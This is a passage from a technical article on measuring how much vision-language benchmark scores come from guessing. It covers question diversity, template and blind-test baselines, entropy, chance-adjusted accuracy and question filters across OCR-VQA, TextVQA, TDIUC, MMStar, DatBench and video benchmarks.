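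Liang and colleagues apply the formula to the questions asked about one image and then average over images. This suits their purpose of training models to ask good questions, but it would overstate the variety of questions in OCR-VQA. The questions about a single cover concern different things, such as the author, the title and the genre, so they could score quite well even if the same five questions appeared on all 207,572 covers. An auditor would have to draw the pairs from different images to detect templates.

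### How varied the answers are

The variety of answers should be measured separately, first by the share of each answer type. In the previews of OCR-VQA, 39% of the questions call for "Yes" or "No". Genre and title questions make up about 21% each, and author questions about 19%. By contrast, Singh and colleagues report that 5.55% of the questions in TextVQA have "yes" or "no" as the majority answer.

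The mean answer length in OCR-VQA is 3.31 words, but this describes a typical answer poorly. The answers for the *Robin Hood Cookbook* have 2, 7, 4, 1 and 1 words, counting "&" as a word. Their mean is 3.0, but none has three words. Long titles raise the average, and the many yes/no answers lower it.

The number of distinct answers is 320,794, which is 32% of the number of questions. The distinct titles and distinct authors add up to 55 more than the distinct answers, presumably because some strings occur as both, as when a book about a painter has the painter's name as its title.

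A large number of distinct answers can hide a few very common ones. The share covered by the k most common answers is

coverage(k) = (number of questions with one of those k answers) / N

In OCR-VQA, "Yes" and "No" are the answers to about 39% of the questions. With the 32 genres added, 34 strings account for about 60% of the answers. The remaining questions have more than 320,000 different answers.

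Singh and colleagues similarly calculate the best possible score for a model that can only choose answers from a fixed list. A perfect model could reach 88.9% on VQA v2 with the 3,129 most common answers, but only 48.46% on TextVQA with a list of 8,000. The most common TextVQA answer, "yes", is the majority answer to 4.71% of the questions.

Entropy combines the whole distribution into one number:

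H = −Σ p(a) × log₂ p(a), summed over all answers a

An even split between "yes" and "no" has an entropy of 1 bit, and an even split among 32 genres has 5 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy, H, gives the equivalent number of equally common answers, which is easier to interpret.

OCR-VQA's published totals give a rough upper limit on the entropy of its answers. If titles were all equally common, and authors were too, title questions would have an entropy of 17.6 bits and author questions 16.8 bits. The average weighted by question type is 0.39 × 1 + 0.21 × 5 + 0.21 × 17.6 + 0.19 × 16.8, or about 8.3 bits. The mix of types adds another 1.9 bits, for a total of about 10.3. This is equivalent to roughly 1,200 equally common answers, far fewer than 320,794. The true figure is lower, since some genres and authors are more common than others.

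Even 1,200 overstates how hard it is to guess an answer, because a model is given the question, and a question like "Is this book related to Law?" can only be answered "Yes" or "No". The entropy of the answers to each template is a better guide to how hard guessing is.

Papers also use the word "entropy" for different things. *An Entropy Clustering Approach for Assessing Visual Question Difficulty* (2020) calculates it from the ten human answers to a single VQA v2 question, so it measures disagreement about one image, not the variety of the dataset. The paper uses natural logarithms, and its values range from 0, when everyone agrees, to 2.303 (3.32 bits), when all ten answers differ.

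### Six benchmarks compared

The table compares OCR-VQA with three older benchmarks written by people and two from 2026. The size of VQA v2 comes from *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022). The figures for BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills, come from *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026). A dash means these papers give no figure.

| Benchmark | Questions | Mean question length | Distinct questions | Mean answer length | Distinct answers |
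|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR-VQA | 1,002,146 | 6.46 words | about 69 (0.007%) | 3.31 words | 320,794 (32%) |
| VQA v2 | 1.1 million | 5 to 6.3 words | – | 1.1 words | 3.4% |
| TextVQA | 45,336 | 7.16 or 7.18 words | 37,912 (83.6%) | 1.58 or 1.7 words | 26,263 |
| DocVQA | 50,000 | 8.12 words | 35,362 (70.7%) | 2.17 words | 63.2% |
| BabyVision | 388 | 25.9 words | – | – | – |
| PoVisLE | 2,366 | 18.7 tokens | – | usually 1 or 2 tokens | – |

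Some of these numbers are inconsistent. Singh and colleagues give one mean length for TextVQA's questions in the text and another in a caption. The caption to another chart mentions 23,184 unique questions, which would be 51%, not 83.6%. The paper also describes the 26,263 distinct answers as 49.2%, but dividing by 45,336 gives 57.9%. Recounting from the released files is safer for a serious comparison.

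PoVisLE's question length is measured in tokens, about 13% of which are punctuation, so its questions have roughly 16 words. They also include instructions about the form of the answer, which make them longer without adding anything to look for in the image. The two newest benchmarks also differ in answer type. PoVisLE's questions are 36.7% yes/no, 36.1% multiple-choice and 27.2% open-ended, while BabyVision's are 34.8% multiple-choice and 65.2% fill-in-the-blank.

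Mean question length is similar in OCR-VQA, VQA v2 and TextVQA, but it does not measure variety. A thousand copies of one seven-word question have the same mean length as a thousand different seven-word questions. TextVQA's questions are on average less than a word longer than OCR-VQA's, yet TextVQA has about 550 times as many distinct questions in a dataset less than a twentieth of the size.

### Variety does not show that the image is needed

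A question with unusual wording can still have an easily guessed answer. An invented example is "What colour is the ripe banana that the woman in the striped apron is holding beside the market stall?" This 19-word question probably doesn't appear twice in any dataset, but the answer is almost certainly yellow, which people can guess without the picture. OCR-VQA's title question is the opposite case, since its wording never changes but its answer is hard to guess.

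Repeating questions can guard against models that ignore the image. According to *VQA and Visual Reasoning*, VQA v2 pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers. A model that ignores the image will give the same answer both times and get at least one wrong. The pairing also means that at most about half of the questions can be distinct, so VQA v2 scores poorly on a count of unique strings.

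A model may not need a long question at all. Kołos and colleagues removed the questions from PoVisLE's multiple-choice items, leaving only the images and options. The six model configurations they tested still scored between 39.5% and 56.0%, only 5 to 17 points lower than with the questions. Random guessing scores 0.38%, because a model has to choose correctly in every rotation of the options. The correct option often fits the image better than the others, so the wording of the question matters less than its length suggests.

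### K2Q and the effect of varied templates

The most detailed test of whether varied templates are worth the effort is *What is the value of {templates}?* (Zmigrod, Shetty and colleagues, 2024), which studies key information extraction, the task of finding particular fields in a document, such as the total on a receipt. Earlier researchers had turned such data into questions with a single template, "What is the value for the {key}?" Zmigrod and colleagues built a more varied collection, K2Q, from five existing datasets of advertising records, receipts, invoices and similar business documents, charity reports, and registration forms.

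Three researchers who knew the data wrote 138 templates, between 17 and 50 for each dataset, and at least one of the others reviewed each one. A program filled in the templates to make 308,491 questions on about 12,000 documents. Some questions use one field to ask about another, as in "Is manager the title of James A. Coppola?" Half of the yes/no questions contain a wrong value, taken from the same field elsewhere in the dataset, from related fields in the same document, or from other values in the same format. Zmigrod and colleagues dropped questions that could refer to several lines of a receipt, such as which item cost $10 when two did.

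Three people then checked a sample and found problems in 5.52% of the questions. Half of these problems came from errors in the original datasets. The templates accounted for 1.15%.

Zmigrod and colleagues compared K2Q with the older approach by applying the single template to the same five datasets. They measured self-BLEU on samples of 5,000 test questions. To measure perplexity, they trained GPT-2, a small language model, on each set of questions and tested it on DocVQA and DUDE, two document benchmarks with human-written questions.

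| Questions | Self-BLEU, up to 2 words | Self-BLEU, up to 4 words | Perplexity on DUDE | Perplexity on DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUDE | 0.73 | 0.40 | 28.5 | 35.9 |
| DocVQA | 0.83 | 0.58 | 45.1 | 27.4 |
| K2Q | 0.92 | 0.83 | 229.6 | 228.6 |
| Single template | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1592.8 | 928.5 |

Using K2Q's 138 templates instead of one cuts perplexity by a factor of about seven on DUDE and four on DocVQA. K2Q is still recognizably templated, and it is much further from the human-written sets than those sets are from each other. On four-word self-BLEU, K2Q covers only about 40% of the distance from the single template to DocVQA.

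Zmigrod and colleagues then trained three document models, Donut, Pix2Struct and DocLLM, on each kind of question. For a fair comparison, they reduced K2Q to about the size of the single-template set. They scored answers by edit distance. An answer with one wrong letter out of five gets 0.8, and one that is at least half wrong gets 0. The table gives the average score over the five datasets, on a scale of 0 to 100.

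| Model | Trained on single template, tested on varied | Trained on varied, tested on varied | Trained on single template, tested on single template | Trained on varied, tested on single template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut | 17.9 | 67.1 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| Pix2Struct | 28.4 | 75.4 | 78.3 | 40.0 |
| DocLLM | 54.4 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 83.1 |

Training on one template and testing on many greatly lowers the score for all three models. Training on many and testing on one lowers it by a smaller proportion in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, but only DocLLM, the largest of the three with 1.5 billion parameters, still performs well. Donut loses 28 points and Pix2Struct loses 38 on a very simple question, just because they had not trained on it.

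Wording explains only part of this. The single-template set has no yes/no questions, and Donut and Pix2Struct could not answer any after training on it. In K2Q, between 32% and 62% of the questions in each dataset are yes/no. The registration forms have the highest share, so a model that gets every yes/no question wrong can score at most about 38 there. Pix2Struct scored 29.7, which implies about 79 on the remaining questions, not far below its 85.6 on the template it was trained on. Most of the apparent damage from narrow training on this dataset therefore comes from a missing answer type. On the advertising records, the same calculation gives about 31, compared with 79.0 on the training template, so the new questions there were harder for Pix2Struct even with yes/no questions excluded.

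Adding more questions from the same templates helped little: training on all of K2Q instead of the reduced version improved scores by 1.5% to 3% on average, depending on the model. Varied wording also doesn't necessarily make questions harder. GPT-4, working from the document's text and without extra training, averaged 72.8 on K2Q and 58.0 on the single template. The yes/no questions probably helped, since a guess is right half the time. K2Q's questions also describe the requested information, while the single template is often vague.

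In a later experiment, Liang and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on 10,000 questions from SAT, an existing training set, and then asked it to write its own questions about new images. The diversity of its questions fell from 0.28 to 0.17, and its average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks fell from 60.5% to 57.5%. Training the model instead on questions it had written, rewritten and filtered itself raised diversity to 0.35 and accuracy to 62.3%. The filter also selected for difficulty and for reliance on the image, so greater variety may explain only part of the gain in accuracy.

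## Working out what guessing from the template scores

An auditor can use a benchmark's questions and reference answers alone, without running any model, to calculate the score that guessing from the template would get. If a model scores no higher than that, its score is no evidence that it used the images.

### One answer for everything, for each template or for each slot value

The simplest guesser gives the same answer to every question. Its score is the share of questions that have the most common answer:

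G(overall) = max p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of questions with reference answer a. A better guesser gives the most common answer for each template, and its expected score is a weighted sum over the templates:

G(template) = Σ w(t) × max p(a | t), summed over templates t

The weight w(t) is the share of all questions that come from template t, and p(a | t) is the share of those with answer a. A stronger guesser also uses the value in the slot, so it can answer "Yes" when the question names one genre and "No" when it names another:

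G(slot) = Σ w(t, v) × max p(a | t, v), summed over templates t and slot values v

In an invented set of 100 questions, 30 ask "Is this book related to cooking?", with 22 answers of "Yes" and 8 of "No". Another 30 ask the same about travel, with 8 answers of "Yes" and 22 of "No". The other 40 ask how many people are on the cover, and the answer is "1" for 20 of them. Giving the same answer to every question scores at most 30%, since "Yes" and "No" are each correct 30 times. Giving the most common answer for each template scores 50%, with 30 correct answers on the genre questions and 20 on the counting questions. Using the genre as well raises the score to 64%, because 22 answers are then correct for each genre.

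The slot-value baseline is too high when few questions share a value. If a value occurs only once, its most common answer is that question's reference answer, so the guess is always right. Even if "Yes" and "No" are equally likely, the more common answer is correct for an average of 75% of questions when three share a value, and 62% when ten do. Auditors can avoid this by finding the most common answers in one part of the data, such as the training set, and scoring them on another.

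The weights must also match how the benchmark counts questions. *SAVU-BENCH* (2026), a test of spatial understanding from sound and images, has a task with 66 two-choice and 15 four-choice questions. If each question counts once, random guessing scores (66 × 1/2 + 15 × 1/4) / 81 = 45.4%. But the benchmark repeats every question with its options in each rotation and computes accuracy over all the repetitions. A four-choice question therefore counts four times and a two-choice question twice, which lowers the score for random guessing to 42.2%.

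All three baselines miss some patterns. CLEVR, the templated dataset of simple solids, includes questions about whether an object exists. Always giving the most common answer to these scored 50%, but the question-only network of Johnson and colleagues scored 60%. They suspected that the network could guess the answer from the length of the description, because a scene is less likely to contain a "large red cube" than a "red cube". Counting questions were harder to balance, since each scene has only three to ten objects. Always giving the most common count scored 35%, and the question-only network scored 42%. If the eleven possible answers had been equally common, always giving the same one would have scored 9%.

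Such patterns can affect much of a benchmark. VSI-Bench has over 5,000 questions, and according to *SpatialDuet* (2026), a later debiased version keeps only the 2,362 that a text-only model cannot answer from non-visual patterns.

### When a wrong answer earns partial credit

Under a scoring rule with partial credit, the best fixed answer may not be the most common one. If s(c, a) is the credit for answering c when the reference is a, the template baseline becomes

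G(template) = Σ w(t) × max over c of [ Σ p(a | t) × s(c, a) ]

Suppose the true distance is 1 metre in 40% of the questions from a template, 4 metres in 30% and 5 metres in 30%. Under mean relative accuracy, the measure VSI-Bench uses for numerical answers, always answering "1" scores 40%. Always answering "4" scores 30% + 0.6 × 30% = 48%, because it also earns 0.6 of a point whenever the true distance is 5 metres.

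Yang and colleagues reported a baseline for VSI-Bench that always gives the most frequent answer for each task. Seven of the 12 open-source models they tested scored below chance level. The baseline may be too low for distances and sizes, where a different fixed answer could score higher.

The consensus rule, which can accept both "yes" and "no" for the same question, also raises the score for guessing on yes/no questions. For *Yin and Yang*, Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) had crowd workers alter cartoon scenes so that the answer to most questions was "yes" for one scene and "no" for a nearly identical one. Always answering "no" still scored 63.85% on this balanced set. A model that scores 65% on it is therefore only about one percentage point better than always answering "no", although 65% looks well above chance for a yes/no test.

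### Entropy and guessing accuracy

The entropy of the answers given the template measures how uncertain the answer remains once the template is known:

H(A | T) = −Σ w(t) × Σ p(a | t) × log₂ p(a | t)

The inner sum is the entropy of the answers to one template, and the outer sum averages it over the templates. Answers with lower entropy are generally easier to guess, but templates with the same entropy can have very different guessing scores, as two invented examples show.

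| "Is there a chair in the room?" | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Yes | 50% |
| No | 50% |

| "How many chairs are in the room?" | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 81% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 4 | 6% |

The answers to each template have an entropy of 1.00 bit, but always guessing the most common answer is right 50% of the time for the yes/no question and 81% of the time for the count question. The guessing score depends only on how frequent the most common answer is, while entropy also depends on how the remaining answers are spread.

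Entropy does set a lower limit on the guessing score. It is the average of −log₂ p(a), and no answer has a smaller value of −log₂ p(a) than the most common one. It follows that

G(template) ≥ 2^(−H(A | T))

With 1 bit of entropy, guessing must score at least 50%. This lower limit is little use when a benchmark mixes easy and hard templates. OCR-VQA's answers have an entropy of at most about 8.3 bits once the question type is known, which guarantees only a 0.3% score from guessing. The actual score is around 22%. The gap is large because the yes/no questions are easy to guess, while the thousands of different titles and authors raise the average entropy. Auditors who report entropy should therefore report it for each template, alongside the guessing score.

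### What guessing earns on OCR-VQA

Any guessing score for OCR-VQA is an estimate, because Mishra and colleagues do not report the number of questions of each type or the balance between "Yes" and "No" answers. Their totals do narrow the range. If each of the 207,572 books has one title question, one genre question and at most one author question, these account for at most 622,716 of the 1,002,146 questions. That leaves at least 379,430 questions, or 37.9%, for yes/no, year and edition. Two yes/no questions per book would make up 41.4% of all questions.

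In the public previews, 39% of the questions are yes/no, and almost none ask for a year or edition. Of the 308 yes/no questions, 150 have the answer "Yes" and 158 have "No". Always answering "Yes" would therefore score about 19% on the whole dataset, and always answering "No" about 20%.

Guessing separately for each question type adds little to the score. Travel is the genre of 18 of the 164 books, so always answering "Travel" to "What type of book is this?" should be right about one time in ten. The most common title can belong to fewer than 2% of the covers, and an author would need over 2,000 covers to account for 1% of them.

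| Question type | Share of questions | Best fixed answer is right | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 39% | 51% | 20 |
| Genre | 21% | about 10% | 2 |
| Title | 21% | under 2% | under 0.5 |
| Author | 19% | probably under 1% | under 0.2 |
| Total | 100% | | about 22 |

The estimate assumes that the previews are typical of the dataset, but the total would not change much if they weren't. If Travel covered 20% of the books instead of 10%, guessing would score only two points higher.

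Genre questions alone cannot account for the 14.3% that Mishra and colleagues report for image features. The image-only system would have had to answer 69% of them correctly, and the full system answered only 22.0% correctly. The image-only system must have answered some other questions correctly, yet it did worse than always answering "No", which suggests a problem with its training.

Their full system's 58.2% on yes/no questions should be compared with the score of a guesser that uses the genre in the question, rather than with the 51% from always giving the same answer. In the previews, always answering "Yes" to questions about Travel would be correct about 18 times out of 19.

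A simple formula gives the score for this kind of guessing over all genres. Suppose half the yes/no questions have the answer "Yes" and name the book's own genre, and the other half have the answer "No" and name one of the 32 genres at random. The guesser answers "Yes" for every genre with more than 1/32 of the books and "No" for the rest. Its accuracy is

accuracy = 1/2 + D/2

where D is the sum of (genre's share of the books − 1/32) over those larger genres. To reach 58.2%, D has to be 0.164. Travel alone, at about 10% of the books, would contribute 0.07. If the 16 largest genres held three quarters of the books, D would be 0.25 and guessing would score 62.5%, more than the full system did.

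The three-quarters figure is only an assumption, and genre counts for the whole catalogue should replace it. But even a moderate imbalance between genres would explain all of the 58.2%, so this score is not good evidence that the system used the covers. With the genre tilt at 62.5%, the guessing score for the whole dataset would rise from about 22% to about 27%.

### How the mix of questions changes the total

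A benchmark's overall score depends on its mix of question types as well as on the model. The table shows averages of the accuracies Mishra and colleagues report for their full system, weighted first by the mix in the OCR-VQA previews and then by an invented mix with equal numbers of title, author and genre questions and no yes/no questions.

| Question type | Accuracy | Guessing | Share in the OCR-VQA mix | Share without yes/no |
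|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 58.2% | 51% | 39% | 0% |
| Title | 48.5% | under 2% | 21% | 33% |
| Author | 42.9% | under 1% | 19% | 33% |
| Genre | 22.0% | about 10% | 21% | 33% |
| Total accuracy | | | 46% | 38% |
| Total from guessing | | | 22% | 4% |

Removing the yes/no questions lowers the system's total by 8 points and the guessing score by 18, so the system's lead over guessing grows from about 24 points to about 34. Anyone who saw only the system's totals would probably conclude that the version without yes/no questions was just harder.

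The mix of question types can also change which model comes first. In *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, Kafle and Kanan (2017) built TDIUC, a dataset of 1,654,167 questions in 12 types. Some questions came from earlier datasets, templates generated others, and volunteers wrote the rest. "Absurd" questions are about objects that are not in the image, and the right answer is always "Does not apply". Kafle and Kanan compared MLP, a plain neural network, with MCB, which combines image and question features in a more elaborate way. The table gives accuracies in percent for five of the types.

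| Question type | Share of questions | Most common answer for the type | Question-only | MLP | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object presence | 39.7% | 50.00 | 69.06 | 92.33 | 91.84 |
| Absurd | 22.2% | 100.00 | 96.71 | 95.96 | 83.44 |
| Counting | 10.0% | 36.19 | 44.51 | 51.12 | 50.29 |
| Sport | 1.9% | 22.05 | 18.87 | 90.24 | 92.47 |
| Uses of objects | 0.03% | 11.70 | 16.37 | 13.45 | 33.92 |
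| All questions together | | 51.15 | 62.74 | 81.07 | 79.20 |
| Average of the 12 types | | 31.11 | 39.31 | 60.87 | 65.75 |

MLP scores higher than MCB when every question counts equally, but lower when every question type does. The absurd questions give MLP an advantage of almost 3 points in the overall score. The question-only model got 96.71% of these questions right without seeing the image, but only 6.77% when the same questions were asked about images that did contain the object they mention. It had learned to answer "Does not apply" to certain questions whatever the image showed.

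Absurd and object-presence questions contribute about 42 of the 51 points that guessing earns overall. In their earlier review, Kafle and Kanan found a similar imbalance in the first VQA dataset. Improving accuracy by 15% on questions beginning with "Is" or "Are" would raise overall accuracy by 5%, but the same improvement on "Why" and "Where" questions would raise it by only 0.6%.

Averaging by type gives tiny types a lot of influence. TDIUC has only 521 questions about the uses of objects, about 30% of them in the test set. MCB's 20-point lead on this type accounts for 1.7 of its 4.9-point lead in the average. Accuracy measured on so few questions is also imprecise.

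The image helps much more on some question types than on others, which neither total shows. On sport questions, it raises accuracy from about 20% to over 90%. On counting questions, MLP scores 51.12%, less than 7 points above the question-only model, and always giving the most common number would achieve more than two thirds of that score. A reader who saw only MLP's overall accuracy of 81.07% would not guess that its counting was so poor.

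Common answers can dominate even within a question type, so Kafle and Kanan also calculated accuracy separately for each answer and averaged the results. This way, a guesser that always answers "two" gets 100% on one of the 16 possible counts and 0% on the other 15, so it scores about 6% instead of 36%. The best MCB variant fell from 93.06% to 38.53% on recognizing scenes, where five answers cover over 80% of the questions. This measure gives a lot of weight to rare answers, so it is best used alongside ordinary accuracy.

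Another way to allow for guessing is to rescale the score:

adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance-adjusted accuracy gives random choice a score of 0 and a perfect model a score of 1, or 100%. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare models on eight spatial benchmarks with different numbers of answer options. GPT-5 averaged 43.06, compared with 86.41 for people. On one benchmark, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored −3.39, slightly worse than random choice.

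This adjustment accounts for the number of options but not for predictable answers. If one of two options is right 70% of the time, always choosing it gives an adjusted score of 40. Using that 70% as "chance" in the formula gives 0 instead. For OCR-VQA's yes/no questions, the 58.2% becomes 16 if chance is set at 50%, but the adjusted score is negative if guessing from the genre scores 62.5% and that figure is used as chance.

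Papers also need to say which average they report. *RevealBelief* (2026) averages VSI-Bench's four groups of multiple-choice tasks and notes that the result is not the benchmark's usual eight-task score. If papers listed the accuracy, number of questions and guessing score for each question type, readers could calculate whichever average they need.

### Question-only results from 2015 and 2016

Researchers found high scores for guessing in the earliest VQA datasets, whose questions mostly came from people. *Ask Your Neurons* (Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz, 2015) tested a neural network on DAQUAR, a set of 12,468 questions and answers about indoor scenes. The network scored 19.43% with the images and 17.15% without them. On a smaller version of the test with 297 questions, one variant scored higher without the images (32.32%) than with them (29.27%), though the difference is only about nine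 questions.

People who answered DAQUAR's questions without the images scored 7.34%, less than half the question-only network's score. The network had learned which answers were common by training on thousands of questions from the same dataset, whereas the people didn't know this and got little help from common sense.

Agrawal and colleagues found the same on the photographs in the first VQA dataset, where people who couldn't see the images scored 40.81%. A simple model that used only the common words in each question and its first three words scored 48.09%, and their best question-only model scored 50.39%. On questions with numerical answers, always giving the most common answer for the question type scored 35.77%. Their best model with images scored 36.77%, only one point higher.

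Zhang and colleagues looked at the yes/no questions about the dataset's cartoon scenes. Always answering "yes" scored 68.67% under the consensus rule, although about 56% of the yes/no answers were "yes". A baseline that looked up the most common answer for a question's first four words scored 75.11%, and a question-only network scored 78.90%. Their own model, which also used the scene, scored 79.20%.

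| Dataset | Always "yes" | Most common answer for the type or opening words | Best question-only model | Best model with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAQUAR (2015) | – | – | 17.15% | 19.43% |
| VQA, photographs (2015) | 29.66% | 37.54% | 50.39% | 57.75% |
| VQA, yes/no questions on cartoons (2015) | 68.67% | 75.11% | 78.90% | 79.20% |

The small gains from images partly reflect how weak the image models were at the time, but better language models also raised the question-only scores. The review by Kafle and Kanan lists a later question-only model at 25.57% on DAQUAR, above the 19.43% that Malinowski and colleagues had reached with images. A question-only score is therefore a lower limit on the accuracy possible from the text alone.

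Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, tested whether models changed their answers to a question when the image changed. They used 263 questions, each paired with at least 25 images. For 56% of these questions, a standard model gave the same answer for at least half the images. Two newer models that could focus on particular parts of an image did this for 42% and 40% of the questions.

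These answers were predictable because people choose what to ask about after seeing the picture. They asked "What covers the ground?" only when there was snow. The answer to questions beginning "Are there leaves on" was almost always "no", since few people think to ask about leaves when a tree has them. Other regularities came from the images. In the cartoon scenes, the answer to "Is it raining?" was always "no" because the clip-art library had no rain.

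## Testing models with the image removed

A guessing baseline covers only the patterns that an auditor thinks to count. In a blind test, the auditor runs a model on the questions without their images, so the model can use anything it has learned, including regularities nobody has noticed. The auditor then runs the same model with the images and compares both scores with chance. The blind score depends on the prompt, what replaces the image and how the auditor counts refusals.

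### Replacing the image and wording the prompt

Testers can withhold an image by sending only the text, but some models won't run without an image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced the MMStar benchmark, reports that most models accepted text alone but two needed a plain grey image. A blank image changes the task slightly, because "No" is the correct answer to "Is there a dog in the image?" when the image is a grey or black rectangle. A model that bases its answers on the blank image can therefore score well on a benchmark where "No" is usually right.

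A model's accuracy without images also depends on the prompt. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 without images using two prompts. The original prompt still referred to an image, while the other added that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower when told the image was missing on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, the set of exam-style questions, it scored higher with the original prompt in 23 of 30 subjects and lower in five. Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on two biomedical benchmarks, perhaps because its training data included their questions or similar ones.

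Refusals can change the score even more. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 yes/no questions because it has no image, and gets 28 of the other 40 right. Its blind score is 28% if refusals count as wrong, 70% if the auditor leaves them out, and 58% if each refusal gets half a point, the expected score for a random guess.

Refusals affected this test on Video-MME, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about videos. Its creators reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored under 15% without the videos, and took this as evidence that the questions required them. The score was suspicious because random guessing among four options would get 25%. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told the model not to refuse, and it scored 41.4% without the videos.

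Worked examples in the prompt can also reduce refusals. With two examples, the average blind score of the language model Qwen1.5-72B on six benchmarks rose from 26.9% to 43.6%, according to *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*

Telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing therefore lowered its score, while telling Gemini 1.5 Pro the same thing and forbidding it to refuse raised its score. No single wording suits every model, so it is safer to try both kinds of prompt, report how often the model refused, and use the highest blind score.

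### Comparing the blind score with chance and with vision

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 models on three video benchmarks, giving them only the questions and answer options. The table shows some of these blind scores in percent. GPT-OSS-120B is a language model that can't process images.

| Model | Video-MME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.2 | 29.8 | 48.6 |
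| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.0 | 37.9 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

They conclude that text alone is enough to answer 40–60% of the questions, but these scores include lucky guesses. Adjusting for chance lowers Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on Video-MME from 58.2% to about 44%, and GPT-5's from 48.2% to about 31%. Both adjusted scores are still high for a test of video understanding.

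Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro date from early 2026. Later models may well score higher without the image, because the stronger models in each family tested here generally did. One year's blind scores are therefore a poor guide to how well the next year's models will guess the answers.

With all three numbers, an auditor can split a score into the points that come from chance, text and video. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.3% on Video-MME when it received 64 frames from each video. Chance accounted for 25.0 points, the text added 14.2 and the video added 23.1. On MMVU the model scored almost the same, 62.6%, but the video added only 14.0 points. With 16 frames instead of 64, the video added only 19.0 points on Video-MME.

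Asadi and colleagues instead divide the blind score by the score with images. Four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks, with figures for individual benchmarks ranging from 60% to 99%. This ratio doesn't correct for chance. For VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, they used 430 yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that scores 70% on such questions with the images and 50% by guessing randomly without them would keep 71% of its accuracy without having learned anything from the text.

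The MMStar paper also tests whether a model saw the test questions during its training on images and text. It subtracts the underlying language model's score from the vision-language model's score without images, and calls any positive difference leakage. For example, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% on MMMU, an earlier version of MMMU-Pro, with the images and 43.6% without them. Its language model scored 25.7%, so the leakage was 17.9 points.

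Refusals may explain much of that difference. With two worked examples in the prompt, the same language model scored 35.1%, which would cut the leakage to 8.5 points. Training on images and text may have made the model more willing to answer, or better at answering in the required format.

### From blind scores to filters

A blind test can also filter individual questions. MMStar started with 22,401 questions from six benchmarks, which eight language models tried to answer without the images. Only questions that at most two of the eight models answered correctly were kept, which left 11,607. Three experts then selected 1,500 that they judged to need the image. Gemini Pro, the best of the 22 language models tested without images or worked examples, scored 42.9% on MMMU, where random choice scores 22.1%.

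All eight language models scored close to, but below, the 24.6% expected from random choice on the finished set, although refusals probably lowered their scores. The benchmark's creators took the near-chance scores as a sign that the filter had worked. But the filter had removed questions that these models got right by luck as well as those they could work out, which makes the scores weaker evidence.

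DatologyAI applied the same idea on a larger scale for DatBench. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* describes how the team ran the 27 models from its label check on only the text of questions from 33 datasets. The team removed a question if too many models answered it correctly, with a separate threshold for each dataset. The threshold was one model for OCR-VQA, DocVQA, VQA v2 and all the chart datasets, five for TextVQA, six for MMMU-Pro and eight for RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. The team used higher thresholds to allow for multiple-choice guessing, common answers such as small counts, and lenient scoring.

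| Capability | Questions | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 220,413 | 158,841 | 72.07% |
| Charts | 12,248 | 5,873 | 47.95% |
| Mathematics | 12,367 | 5,908 | 47.77% |
| Text in scenes | 13,990 | 6,054 | 43.27% |
| Counting | 39,079 | 16,263 | 41.62% |
| Documents | 118,580 | 47,898 | 40.39% |
| Locating objects | 36,960 | 10,221 | 27.65% |
| Spatial reasoning | 8,462 | 1,606 | 18.98% |
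| Diagrams and tables | 9,021 | 1,482 | 16.43% |
| All | 471,120 | 254,146 | 53.95% |

VQA v2 supplied 214,354 of the general questions, so the 72% figure mostly describes that dataset. Some of the removed questions clearly don't need an image, such as how many stages a mosquito goes through or how often the digit 2 appears in the numbers from 1 to 30. Models can answer others from what is typical, such as that a toilet is white.

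The DatologyAI team also measured the vision-blind gap, the difference between accuracy with and without images. The gap was 60.2 points for counting and 14.9 for spatial reasoning, even though the filter removed more than twice as large a share of the counting questions. The share removed therefore does not show how much images help. The team attributes the small spatial gap to reliance on text. A simpler explanation is that the models did badly on spatial questions even with the images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, answered only 16.7% of the original spatial questions correctly with images, so its gap on those questions could be at most 16.7 points.

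### How many questions lucky guesses remove

If M models guess independently and each is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of them is right is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^M

The DatologyAI team used this formula to criticize multiple-choice tests, but it also applies to their own filter. For a threshold above one, the chance is the sum of the binomial probabilities for each number of correct models that meets the threshold. The table compares four rules on questions with four options, assuming every model guesses at random.

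| Rule | A question counts as solved if | Solved by luck alone | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar's filter | at least 3 of 8 models are right | 32% | 48% of all questions removed |
| MMStar's preliminary check | at least 6 of 8 models are right | 0.4% | 57.2% of ScienceQA, a set of school science questions |
| Filter of Asadi and colleagues | at least 1 of 3 models is right | 58% | 75.3% of MMMU-Pro removed |
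| DatBench's threshold of six | at least 7 of 27 models are right | 53% | not reported separately |

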